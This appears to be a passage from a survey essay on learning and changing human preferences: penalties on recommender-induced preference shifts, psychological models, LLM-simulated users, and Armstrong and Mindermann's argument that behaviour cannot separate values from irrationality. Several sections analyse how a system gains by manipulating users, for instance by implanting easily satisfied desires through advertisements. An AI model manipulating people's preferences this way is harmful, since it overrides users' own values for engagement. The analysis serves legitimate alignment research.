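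Carroll and colleagues also tested the penalty without relying on any learned model, by comparing four recommenders under the true dynamics. Without a penalty, reinforcement learning (long-horizon training by trial and error) scored 6.33 on the sum of engagement under actual preferences, initial preferences and preferences under random recommendations. With the penalty it scored 16.05, but engagement under users' actual preferences fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. A one-step recommender without a penalty scored 9.69 on the sum, so planning further ahead made the unpenalised system about 35% worse by this measure.

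The rise from 6.33 to 16.05 is less impressive because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise exactly this sum. The result shows that a recommender can learn to keep tastes near the chosen reference points when the penalty is computed correctly, but it cannot show that the sum measures what is good for users. When a learned model replaced the true dynamics, the scores differed noticeably from the true ones, though the penalised recommender still scored higher.

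Several features of the test favoured the method. About two-fifths of the slates in the training data were the same even mix that the random recommender shows, which made that recommender's effects much easier to predict. Carroll and colleagues chose this to represent a platform whose past policies resembled the safe one, but a commercial platform has little reason to show people random content. The simulated users were all equally flexible, and the only part of their state that mattered besides their preferences was their expectation about the feed, which can be inferred from the last slate. Real people's preferences also change because of their beliefs about the world, and Carroll and colleagues expect that capturing this would take far more data, and more varied data.

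Carroll and colleagues assume a known choice model, the most favourable of the conditions, because learning it together with the dynamics seemed too difficult. Algorithms that learn both exist, but Carroll and colleagues say that the best known, Baum–Welch, assumes linear dynamics and a hidden state of known size, and they expect neither assumption to hold for people. They also note that earlier work on preference shifts assumed the entire dynamics, so assuming only the choice model is an improvement. Predicting behaviour alone would avoid this assumption, but the resulting model would contain no preferences, so it could not be used to penalise changes in them.

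### Rules taken from psychology

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) turn three effects that psychologists have studied for decades into formulas, one for each effect. In these formulas, $v_t$ is the recommended item and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is how fast preferences change. Their running example is Alice, who doesn't like sports but keeps getting sports content.

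| Effect | Change in preferences at each step | Alice after many sports recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure: people come to like what they see often | $\gamma(v_t-u_t)$ | Comes to like sports |
| Operant conditioning: people return to what was better than expected | $\gamma\lvert\sigma_t\rvert\,(\mathrm{sgn}(\sigma_t)\,v_t-u_t)$, where $\sigma_t$ is how far the item beat her average past experience | Depends on whether the content surprises her pleasantly |
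| Hedonic adaptation: feelings return to a personal baseline $b$ | $\gamma(b-u_t)$ | Returns to her baseline, whatever she sees |

With $\gamma=0.1$, a mere-exposure user moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards each item shown, so seven showings of the same item close just over half the gap. Curmei and colleagues cite an experiment with pictures of made-up products as evidence of the size of the real effect. Each extra showing raised the rated attractiveness of a picture's proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the picture drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. For adaptation, they cite a study in which people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. These experiments cover minutes or a handful of exposures, so they provide little evidence for choosing $\gamma$ to model months of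 platform use.

The choice of rule for preference change largely determines whether a system has anything to gain from influence. If hedonic adaptation were the only effect, no recommendation could change a preference, so a system would have no incentive to try. Under mere exposure alone, a recommender can draw any user's tastes to any item by showing it often enough. Curmei and colleagues built a recommender for users whose tastes change through mere exposure, and it showed only items in the direction the user's tastes had just moved. It led users around the whole space of content and scored higher than a standard recommender on both engagement and diversity, so a platform that tracked only those two measures would have mistaken the influence for an improvement. The same recommender did worse than the standard one with users whose tastes never changed.

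Curmei and colleagues criticise the 2022 recommender paper for adopting the theory of chosen preferences without discussing whether people behave that way on a platform. The criticism applies to the paper's simulated users but not to its learning method, which doesn't assume that theory. Curmei and colleagues don't claim that any of their own three formulas fits real data. Their operant conditioning formula makes simulated users swing between enthusiasm and boredom, a pattern they had not found in the psychological literature and present as a prediction to test on a deployed system.

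Later hand-written models are mostly variations on the same idea. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) combines a logit choice model, in which people mostly pick what suits them, with a rule that moves a user's profile towards each item they pick, at a speed that depends on the item. Lankireddy and colleagues analyse a recommender that treats users' tastes as fixed when they actually shift towards whatever it shows. The more the recommender relies on its existing estimates of those tastes instead of experimenting, the more it can polarise users.

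Such formulas could now be fitted to experimental data. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the chatbot's internal activations to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding versions. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen and ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions had risen. Mere exposure would predict only the rise, while adaptation towards a baseline would predict both.

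But people's sadness when conversations ended grew by about two points a week rather than returning to a baseline, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the growth came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues interpret the results as a separation between liking something and wanting it. All the models described so far assume that one set of preferences determines both what a person enjoys and what they choose. If the two differ, a model trained on choices would capture what people want but not the decline in how much they like it.

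### Learning from real logs

Researchers were fitting models of changing taste to real records long before anyone proposed penalties on preference shifts. *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs* (2013) modelled online reviewers as gaining experience at their own pace. It found that two people who rate products years apart, but at the same stage of experience, may have more in common than two people who rate products on the same day. The model could identify acquired tastes and estimate when each user had acquired them. In *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past*, Sadhukhan, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) generalised a model of how ants choose between paths. They assume only that the more often someone has chosen an option, the more likely they are to choose it again, and they estimate the strength of this tendency from choice histories, including real ones. Both models describe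 how people's tastes develop through the experiences they actually had, but neither was designed to predict how those tastes would have developed under a different recommender.

The recent method most similar to the 2022 one uses far more data. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, started with 636 million events from 2.5 million users of a short-video platform and filtered them down to 435,000 histories of 150 steps. They trained a language model with eight billion parameters to predict from a user's history how the user would react to a new video, including likes, shares, dislikes and comments. They then used the frozen model's predictions as the reward for training a much smaller recommender. On product and local-business reviews, which the frozen model had not been trained on, the small recommender matched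 or beat much larger language models at identifying which item a user preferred.

In these experiments, the recommender proposes several items for the same history and is rewarded with the rating that the simulator predicts for each. The reward does not include an item's effect on the user's later reactions, so this training gives the recommender no incentive to change anyone's tastes. The simulator could still be used to study such effects by adding each predicted reaction to the history before the next prediction, as in the rollouts described above. The main difference from those rollouts is that Li, Xu and colleagues predict reactions directly, without representing preferences or using a separate choice model. A designer could still approximate a no-influence baseline by giving the simulator a history generated under random recommendations and asking how that user would react to today's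 item. Accurate predictions of ordinary reactions would not guarantee that this answer is right.

### Language models as simulated users

General-purpose language models take less work to use, since one can describe a user in a prompt and ask what that user would do next. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, using three months of complete records from 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. The best of 11 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 out of 100 at predicting what users did, while three human annotators working from the same kind of records scored 56.11. Newer models may well have closed this gap, but the kinds of errors matter as much as the score. The simulated users liked, shared and bought much more often than the real ones, who did so on fewer than 10% of occasions. They also resembled one another too closely.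 The typical difference between two periods of one person's behaviour was 0.29 times the difference between two people for real users, but between 0.7 and 0.87 times for simulated users.

Both errors would distort an estimate of influence. If a simulated user likes nearly everything, changing their preferences brings little extra engagement, so the incentive to influence them looks smaller than it is. If simulated users are all alike, inferring a particular person's initial tastes becomes pointless. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, found a related fault. Simulated users told to browse for longer began to accept items that didn't match their stated tastes and reported more satisfaction. Someone using such a simulator could mistake a change in activity for a change in preferences.

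Chen, Xu and colleagues also measured how much the topics a person engaged with changed from one day to the next. On a scale from 0 (identical topics) to 1 (no topics in common), the average was 0.63 for the real users and 0.17 in LoCoMo, a dataset of synthetic long-term conversations. The comparison is loose because a video feed changes topics by itself and a conversation may not. Still, it suggests that synthetic histories are a poor source for learning natural drift.

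A digital twin is a language model given detailed information about a real person. The added detail helps less than one might expect. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) summarises results for twins built from more than 500 answers per person. The twins predicted other answers with 71.7% accuracy, which is about 88% of the agreement between people's own answers when they take the survey twice. But they reproduced only about half of the effects that experimental treatments had on the real people. The second result is more relevant to preference change, because influence is itself the effect of a treatment.

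Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then ran 19 new studies with people who already had such twins. The twins scored 0.748 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. Simulated people built from 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's was 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone. That is still weak for an objective that requires knowing what a particular user preferred.

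The most direct evidence about simulated change comes from research on persuasion, which concerns beliefs more than tastes, but a preference state in the broad sense includes both. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark the replies that changed their mind. Eight language models played the person who had written the post and judged each reply in 3,016 pairs, each with one successful reply and one unsuccessful one. The models were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some were persuaded too often and others too rarely. Real posters were more often persuaded by replies that introduced new material, whereas the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also agreed with one another more than with the posters, so averaging several of them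 would not remove the error.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people how much they agreed with a claim after each message from an AI persuader. They then put simulated people in the same position. An ordinary language model playing the person being persuaded moved further when the persuader merely repeated the claim than when GPT-5 argued for it. In one case, repeating the claim that governments should not be allowed to censor the internet raised a simulated person's belief from 0.03 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5's arguments hardly changed it.

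The alternative gives the simulated person an explicit set of connected beliefs. A language model splits each message into separate claims, a fixed rule uses those claims to adjust the probabilities of the relevant beliefs, and the model then writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs. This simulated person changed its beliefs less in response to bare repetition than to real arguments. A language model acting as judge scored its conversations 81 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for those of real people and about 64 for those of ordinary simulated people.

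The advantage nearly disappeared when Moore and colleagues checked predictions against individual people. Starting from matched beliefs, the structured simulator had an average error of 0.143, compared with 0.145 for the ordinary language model. When the prediction was simply another participant with similar starting beliefs, the error was 0.151. The comparison covered only one claim because it required a survey of all the related beliefs. The structured simulator also requires a new network of beliefs for every topic.

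## Why behaviour cannot separate values from irrationality

Carroll and colleagues had to assume a choice model to infer preferences from clicks, and no amount of data would have removed the need for an assumption of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even an observer who knew what a person would do in every possible situation could not work out what that person wants without assuming something about how they turn wants into actions.

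### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as having two components, a reward function and a planner. The reward function $R$ gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner $p$ turns the reward function into a policy $\pi$, which represents the person's behaviour, so $p(R)=\pi$. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The choice models in the previous section are simple planners.

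Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers reward functions from behaviour, usually assume a fixed planner, in which people pick the best action or pick better actions more often than worse ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives an example where this goes wrong. A student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say that the student underestimated the work. A planner that allows only random mistakes cannot distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

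Could one learn the planner and the reward function together? Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, including what they would do in situations that never arise. Their theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R)=\pi$. The proof takes two lines:

1. Let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.
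2. Then $p(R)=\pi$.

They call the proof trivial themselves, and the planner in it is absurd, since hardly anyone would act in exactly the same way whatever they wanted. But to exclude it, one has to assume something about planners, and the behaviour can't supply that assumption because the absurd planner predicts it perfectly. The same point in terms of probability is that

$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_{p}P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p)$$

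Nobody can calculate how well a reward function explains a policy without $P(p)$, a prior belief about which planners people have.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every value in a reward function doesn't change the best behaviour, but this is harmless because the ranking of outcomes stays the same. Behaviour in one environment may also reveal only part of what a person values, but an observer can resolve this by watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity about planners remains no matter how many environments the observer sees.

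### Three explanations that fit any behaviour

Take a hypothetical shopper, Nadia, who never buys kitchen gadgets unless an advertisement shows her a countdown timer and a false warning that only two are left. Then she buys one. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs of planner and reward function that reproduce this policy, or any other:

- **Indifferent planner, zero reward.** The planner $p_\pi$ returns $\pi$ for every reward function, and the reward is 0 everywhere. Nadia wants nothing and would have acted the same way whatever she wanted.
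- **Greedy planner, reward for whatever she does.** The planner $p_g$ picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function $R_\pi$ gives 1 to the action that $\pi$ picks in each situation and 0 to all others. Nadia wants to do exactly what she does, and never makes a mistake.
- **Both negated.** The planner $-p_g$ picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function is $-R_\pi$. Nadia hates everything she does and always picks the worst option.

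Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. Each one copies the policy into the planner or the reward function, and all three predict Nadia's behaviour perfectly. A system that tried to serve her would act very differently depending on which pair it accepted. With zero reward, it could do nothing for her. With $R_\pi$, it would treat every purchase as something she wanted, and with $-R_\pi$ it would try to stop her from doing anything she chose.

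If a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ fit someone's behaviour, then so do $-p$ and $-R$, even when the original pair is sensible. The planner $-p$ is defined by $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$, so the two minus signs cancel and $(-p)(-R)=p(R)$.

How much could a system lose by acting on the wrong reward function? Write $V_R^{\pi}$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect under $R$, and $V_R^{*}$ for the most that any policy can expect. The difference is the regret, $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)=V_R^{*}-V_R^{\pi}$. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound from earlier work on corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy $\pi$ the system follows,

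$$\max_{R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\max_{\pi',R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

To see why, compare $R$ with its negation. Reversing the rewards reverses the value of every policy, so

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)+\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,-R)=V_R^{*}+V_{-R}^{*}=\max_{\pi'}V_R^{\pi'}-\min_{\pi'}V_R^{\pi'}$$

The right-hand side is the regret of the worst possible policy under $R$. One of the two regrets on the left must be at least half of that, and choosing the $R$ that maximises the right-hand side gives the bound.

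Suppose a system has to decide whether to buy the gadget for Nadia. Buying is worth either 1 or −1 to her, and not buying is worth the opposite. The wrong decision leaves her 2 worse off than the right one. Tossing a coin leaves her 1 worse off on average in either case, and no other rule has a better worst case. This bound shows that behaviour alone never excludes the bad cases. It includes reward functions that nobody would take seriously, so real systems may typically lose less.

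### Why preferring simple explanations does not settle it

Many theories fit any set of scientific data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that this rule does not eliminate the absurd planners. They measure the complexity $K$ of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them.

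Suppose someone has a short program for a pair that fits the policy. One more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function, gives the policy itself. A few further instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair, for example "return this policy whatever the input" together with "zero everywhere". For every pair $(p,R)$ that fits,

$$K(p_\pi,0)\;\le\;K(p,R)+c$$

where $c$ is the length of the extra instructions. The other two degenerate pairs satisfy the same inequality, so all three are within $c$ of the shortest explanation there is. Similarly, a sensible pair and its negation differ in length by at most $c$.

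These results require a programming language in which the extra instructions are short. A language could encode the sensible pair as the symbol "0" and make everything else very long, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Counting running time as well as length still leaves the indifferent planner among the simplest explanations. Requiring only a simple reward function favours zero reward, and requiring only a simple planner favours the greedy one. Some people suggested requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one could divide the possible situations into two groups and use a different degenerate pair in each.

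The proof shows that degenerate pairs are, to within a constant, as short as possible. The sensible pair could still be just as short, or even the shortest. The constant matters because, in the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit of length halves a pair's probability. If the sensible pair were ten bits shorter than the degenerate ones, Occam's razor would favour it by about a thousand to one.

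Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a further conjecture, that the sensible pair is much longer than the shortest one. Their arguments for it are mostly qualitative. A sensible pair has to specify how large each bias is in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of human irrationality would need many such facts. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures and individuals, and even the order of questions affects how people assess their own values. A decomposition therefore contains information about whoever made it as well as about the person it describes. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for separating it from values.

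These arguments are much weaker than the proofs. They show that the sensible pair is complex, but the shortest program for a human policy must be complex too, since it reproduces everything a person would do. Perhaps that program works by representing what the person wants and how they pursue it. The degenerate pairs, which have to contain the whole policy, would then be slightly longer than the sensible pair. One can reply that the sensible pair also has to specify which actions are mistakes, which takes extra length unless a short program could identify them from the policy alone. Nobody has found such a program, which is some evidence that none exists. Even if the conjecture is false, the result about negation still holds, so simplicity barely distinguishes Nadia's values from their opposite.

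### A purchase after a manipulative advertisement

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same framework to manipulation. They warn that a system might show people manipulative advertisements and conclude from their purchases that they really like the products. Since a policy covers every situation, it includes how a person acts when manipulated.

Their model adds a switch to every situation. If the system leaves the switch off, the person follows their ordinary policy. If the system turns it on, it chooses a new reward function $R^a$, and the person then behaves exactly as someone who wanted to maximise $R^a$ would. For simplicity, the model treats the person's ordinary behaviour as rational. In Nadia's case, turning the switch on means showing her the advertisement.

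The model allows two planners and two reward functions, which makes four combinations.

| Planner | Reward function | Explanation | Fits her behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational with or without the advertisement | New after the advertisement | The advertisement gave Nadia a new desire, and she pursued it rationally | Yes |
| Rational only without the advertisement | Same as before | Nadia still doesn't want the gadget, and the advertisement overrode her choice | Yes |
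| Rational only without the advertisement | New after the advertisement | The advertisement overrode her choice, and by coincidence she now wants what it made her buy | Yes |
| Rational with or without the advertisement | Same as before | Nadia keeps her money | No |

Armstrong and Mindermann define a system as overriding a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret under that function. Suppose buying the gadget is worth −0.5 to Nadia by her original values and 0.8 by the new ones, and not buying is worth 0. By her original values, showing the advertisement has a regret of 0.5. If her values really changed, showing it has no regret, and withholding it would have a regret of 0.8. Her behaviour fits both explanations, but the test for manipulation gives opposite results depending on which one we accept.

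A system that is unsure between the two can still gain by overriding her. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability it assigns to the new values being real. Leaving Nadia alone is worth $V_R^{*}$. Overriding her is worth

$$\epsilon V_{R^a}^{*}+(1-\epsilon)V_R^{\pi^a}$$

where $\pi^a$ is the behaviour the system causes. With the gadget, this is $0.8\epsilon-0.5(1-\epsilon)$, which is positive only if $\epsilon$ is above about 0.38. But the system chooses which desire to create. Suppose it can make Nadia adore a toothpaste that she used to consider very slightly worse than her own, by 0.001. A probability of about one in 800 that the new desire is genuine is then enough to make the advertisement worthwhile. Armstrong and Mindermann expect such cases to exist, because a system can search for new desires that are easy to satisfy and cost little by the person's old values.

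If Nadia starts out less than perfectly rational, the system gains even with no uncertainty about her original values, because it can take over her decisions and make them better than she would. The definition also has no natural zero, so a system that fails to make her perfectly rational counts as overriding her too. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet capture ideas like mental integrity or self-determination.

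The ambiguity affects the three families of objectives differently. If the advertisement overrode Nadia's choice without changing her values, a penalty on true preference shifts would be zero. With a fixed choice model like the one Carroll and colleagues used, the system would treat the purchase as a shift and penalise it anyway. That would deter the advertisement, but for the wrong reason. Objectives that score the purchase by Nadia's preferences from before the advertisement do better, because those preferences are the same under all three explanations. But this holds only because the model assumes that her ordinary behaviour is rational. For a real shopper, who has also seen many earlier advertisements, the designer would have to justify that assumption too.

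### Assumptions that could settle the question

People judge one another's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they did not derive from behaviour alone. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Most people would probably say that the advertisement tricked Nadia, because a countdown timer is a poor reason to start valuing a gadget. A designer could build that belief into a system. But some people would say that she is an adult who made her own choice, and observing her purchase can't show which view is right.

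An observer who knows what form a person's irrationality takes can still infer their preferences from their behaviour. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone near a dangerous hole with rewards on the other side. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which reward they want more. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer.

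Shah and colleagues tried to learn such biases from tasks in which the observer already knows the person's goal. They simulated people moving through small mazes with rewards on some squares. Some of the people were short-sighted or overconfident, for example, and some also acted partly at random. One method learned how the people planned from 7,000 mazes with known rewards, then used what it learned to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. Another method had no known rewards. It started with a model of planning trained to imitate a rational person, then adjusted the model and the inferred rewards together. Shah and colleagues scored each method by the share of the possible reward someone would collect by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards.

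| Source of the planner | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumption of perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assumption of rationality with random mistakes | 79.7% |
| Learning from mazes with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learning planner and rewards together, with a rational starting point | 86.4% |
| Learning planner and rewards together, without that starting point | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, this method learned almost nothing about what they wanted, yet it predicted their moves in new mazes with 72.4% accuracy, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from a rational planner.

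Every method in the table used a neural network that could only approximate planning. With an exact planner, assuming perfect rationality recovered 98.1% of the reward from perfectly rational people and 96.1% from one kind of short-term thinker, but only 8.7% from people who were rational apart from random mistakes. Shah and colleagues concluded that the neural planner's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. This result partly reflects the limits of neural networks in 2019, and the simulated people were much simpler than real ones.

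To apply the method to Nadia, a researcher could pay her to buy the cheapest suitable item from a list, then add countdown timers to the expensive ones. If she paid more than necessary, the researcher would know that the timer had caused a mistake, because her goal was assigned. The researcher could then estimate how often timers make her buy things she doesn't want. This assumes that she adopts the assigned goal, and that timers affect her in the same way when she spends her own money. Shah and colleagues call the general version of the second assumption very strong, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

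### Looking inside the decision

Evidence can also come from sources other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, which means that she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want his money, or she may want to seduce him and hope to flatter him by letting him win. In this situation, the reward functions for these two motives are exact negatives of each other.

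Armstrong and Mindermann then write two short programs that Alice might be following. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the estimate is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if the estimate is below a half. Both programs lead to a call, but they suggest opposite motives. Someone who could read Alice's program might therefore learn her motive, which her action didn't reveal.

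This only works if the variables mean what their names suggest. Someone has to establish that a variable called "chance of winning" tracks the chance of winning, and variables in a human brain aren't labelled at all. In Nadia's case, one might find out whether she compared the gadget with other things she could buy, or whether the timer cut the comparison short. That would be useful evidence, but someone would still have to decide which of these processes expresses her values.

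People may also have no reward function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the assumption that they approximately maximise one, and argues for models that allow for limits on people's reasoning, values with no common scale, and preferences that people construct as they go. If Nadia had no settled view of gadgets before she saw the advertisement, there may be no definite answer to whether it changed her values or overrode them.

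### Borrowing assumptions from language models

Language models learn from an enormous amount of writing in which people explain what others want and why they act as they do. They may therefore already contain the normative assumptions that the theorem calls for. In one of two tests of this idea, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, gave language models one person's choices between sets of objects and asked what the person liked. GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.97 with those of human judges, so it interpreted the choices almost as people do.

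They also asked models to predict which gamble people would choose in each of 9,831 pairs. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff, while people's actual choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, GPT-4o gave answers closer to what people had chosen. People also tend to overestimate how rational others are, so the models seem to have learned this human mistake.

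All the models in that study are now old. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that as models become larger or more advanced, their answers become more human-like in tasks about preferences, while advanced models often answer rationally in tasks about beliefs. This finding is about the models' own choices, so it doesn't show whether newer models predict people better.

Other researchers combine language models with explicit calculation. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to suggest possible goals and actions and Bayes' rule to weigh them, partly because language models alone may rely on shallow shortcuts that fail in unfamiliar cases. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot must infer what its human partner is trying to build. A language model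 predicts what the person would do under each candidate goal and compares the predictions with what they did. The language model thus serves as the planner, and the robot's inference depends on how well that model predicts imperfect people.

In Nadia's case, suppose that one shopper in ten wants the gadget, that 90% of those buy it after seeing the advertisement, and that the advertisement also makes 30% of the others buy it. If the language model estimates that 30% correctly, the probability that a buyer wants the gadget is $0.09/(0.09+0.27)=25\%$. If it assumes people are more rational and estimates 2% instead, the probability rises to $0.09/(0.09+0.018)\approx83\%$. A system that overestimates people's rationality will therefore tend to mistake successful manipulation for satisfied preferences. Language models offer a practical way to obtain normative assumptions, but those assumptions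 need testing on cases where manipulation works.

### The ambiguity that remains with a known planner

Suppose that a designer has settled on a planner and that it is correct. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly what behaviour then reveals under the three planners that researchers use most: perfect rationality and two versions of rationality with random mistakes. If the system uses the inferred reward function in the environment where it learned it, the remaining ambiguity is harmless. In a new environment, there is no such guarantee. (They also study what happens when the assumed planner is slightly wrong, which is a separate problem.)

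A person's past choices may not reveal how much they would value the outcomes of those choices in a new environment. Suppose a shop sells a surprise box that contains a book half the time and a toy half the time. One customer values the book at 10 and the toy at 0, and another has the opposite values. Both expect 5 from the box, so they order it equally often. If the shop starts putting only books in the boxes, a box becomes worth 10 to one customer and 0 to the other, but the shop cannot tell from their past orders which customer is which. Counterfactual objectives face this problem because they apply a person's preferences to a world without the system's influence, where the same choices may have different consequences.

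Beliefs add to the ambiguity. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far behaviour determines an agent's world model, or its picture of how things in its environment affect one another. It also studies what the agent might do in new situations when several world models fit its behaviour. Nadia may have bought the gadget because she believed the warning that only two were left. Her values and reasoning could then both be intact, and the advertisement would have worked by deceiving her.

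Economists have the same problem when they infer preferences from people's choices over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and explain that a model can fit behaviour perfectly and still have the wrong rewards. However, some predictions about new situations hold for every reward function that fits. Where past policies varied enough, economists can also make some predictions without inferring preferences. A shop that has sometimes shown countdown timers and sometimes left them out could predict how much its sales would fall without them, but to know whether its customers would be better off, it would need to know what they want.

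## Why behaviour does not settle how preferences change

If a designer accepts the planner that Carroll and colleagues assumed, a logit choice model, a month of someone's choices gives a usable estimate of their preferences. A second month gives a second estimate, but the two can differ even if the person's preferences have not changed. Fixing the form of the planner rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations at any one moment, but it leaves several possible accounts of how the person got from one moment to the next.

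### From 60% to 80%

A user who can watch either a cooking video or a news clip picks cooking 60% of the time. The recommender then fills the feed with cooking for a month, after which the user picks cooking 80% of the time. Let $v$ be how much more the user values the cooking video than the news clip, and let $\beta$ be the user's decisiveness, meaning how closely choices follow preferences. If $P$ is the chance of picking cooking, the logit rule gives

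$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta v$$

The left-hand side is 0.41 at 60% and 1.39 at 80%. If $\beta$ was 1 in both months, $v$ rose from 0.41 to 1.39. If $v$ stayed at 0.41, $\beta$ rose from 1 to 3.4. Both explanations predict the same choices, but a penalty on shifts away from initial preferences is 0.98 each time the user picks cooking in the first case and zero in the second. Both parameters may also have changed. If $\beta$ doubled, for instance, $v$ rose only to 0.69 and the penalty is 0.29.

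*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves in general that multiplying every utility by some number and dividing decisiveness by the same number leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. Researchers usually deal with this by fixing a scale. That paper sets the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, and *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) makes the weights in a person's reward function add up to 1. Such a convention is harmless at a single moment, but when preferences are compared across two moments, a user who has come to care more about everything on offer can only appear more decisive. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, every taste is a vector of the same length, so tastes can change direction but cannot strengthen overall. With real users, that convention would let a system turn a mild liking into a craving without penalty. Holding decisiveness ($\beta$)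 constant instead would penalise the system when users merely become surer of their choices.

Choices among more items narrow the possibilities somewhat. Suppose the same user at first picks a music video over the news clip 55% of the time. If only decisiveness changed, that figure must rise to 67%, because every log-odds grows by the same factor of 3.4. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) shows that if utilities stay fixed, the choices determine how decisiveness changes over time, up to a constant factor. So if the user still picks music 55% of the time after the month, some preference must have changed. But the preference for cooking may have stayed the same, because the user may have become 3.4 times as decisive and come to value music less.

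Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, faced the same problem when he studied whether married women worked in successive years. He could estimate the influence of education, income and children from the women's choices only up to an unknown factor. He assumed that these influences stayed the same from year to year, which let him estimate whether the random part of the decision had grown or shrunk, and he found that it had hardly changed. A recommender's designer could do the same with something whose value to the user seems stable, such as a small payment. If the user's choices also follow the payment more consistently after the month, the user has probably become more decisive. This inference assumes that the payment matters as much to the user as it did before, which clicks alone can't show.

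### Learning what one likes

The user may have learned about their own tastes from the month of cooking videos. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer whose tastes never change but who doesn't know them. After each experience, the consumer notes how enjoyable it was and re-estimates the value of every item by a least-squares regression on everything experienced so far. The consumer then uses these estimates to choose. To someone who recorded only the choices, the consumer's preferences would seem to change, even though the tastes are constant.

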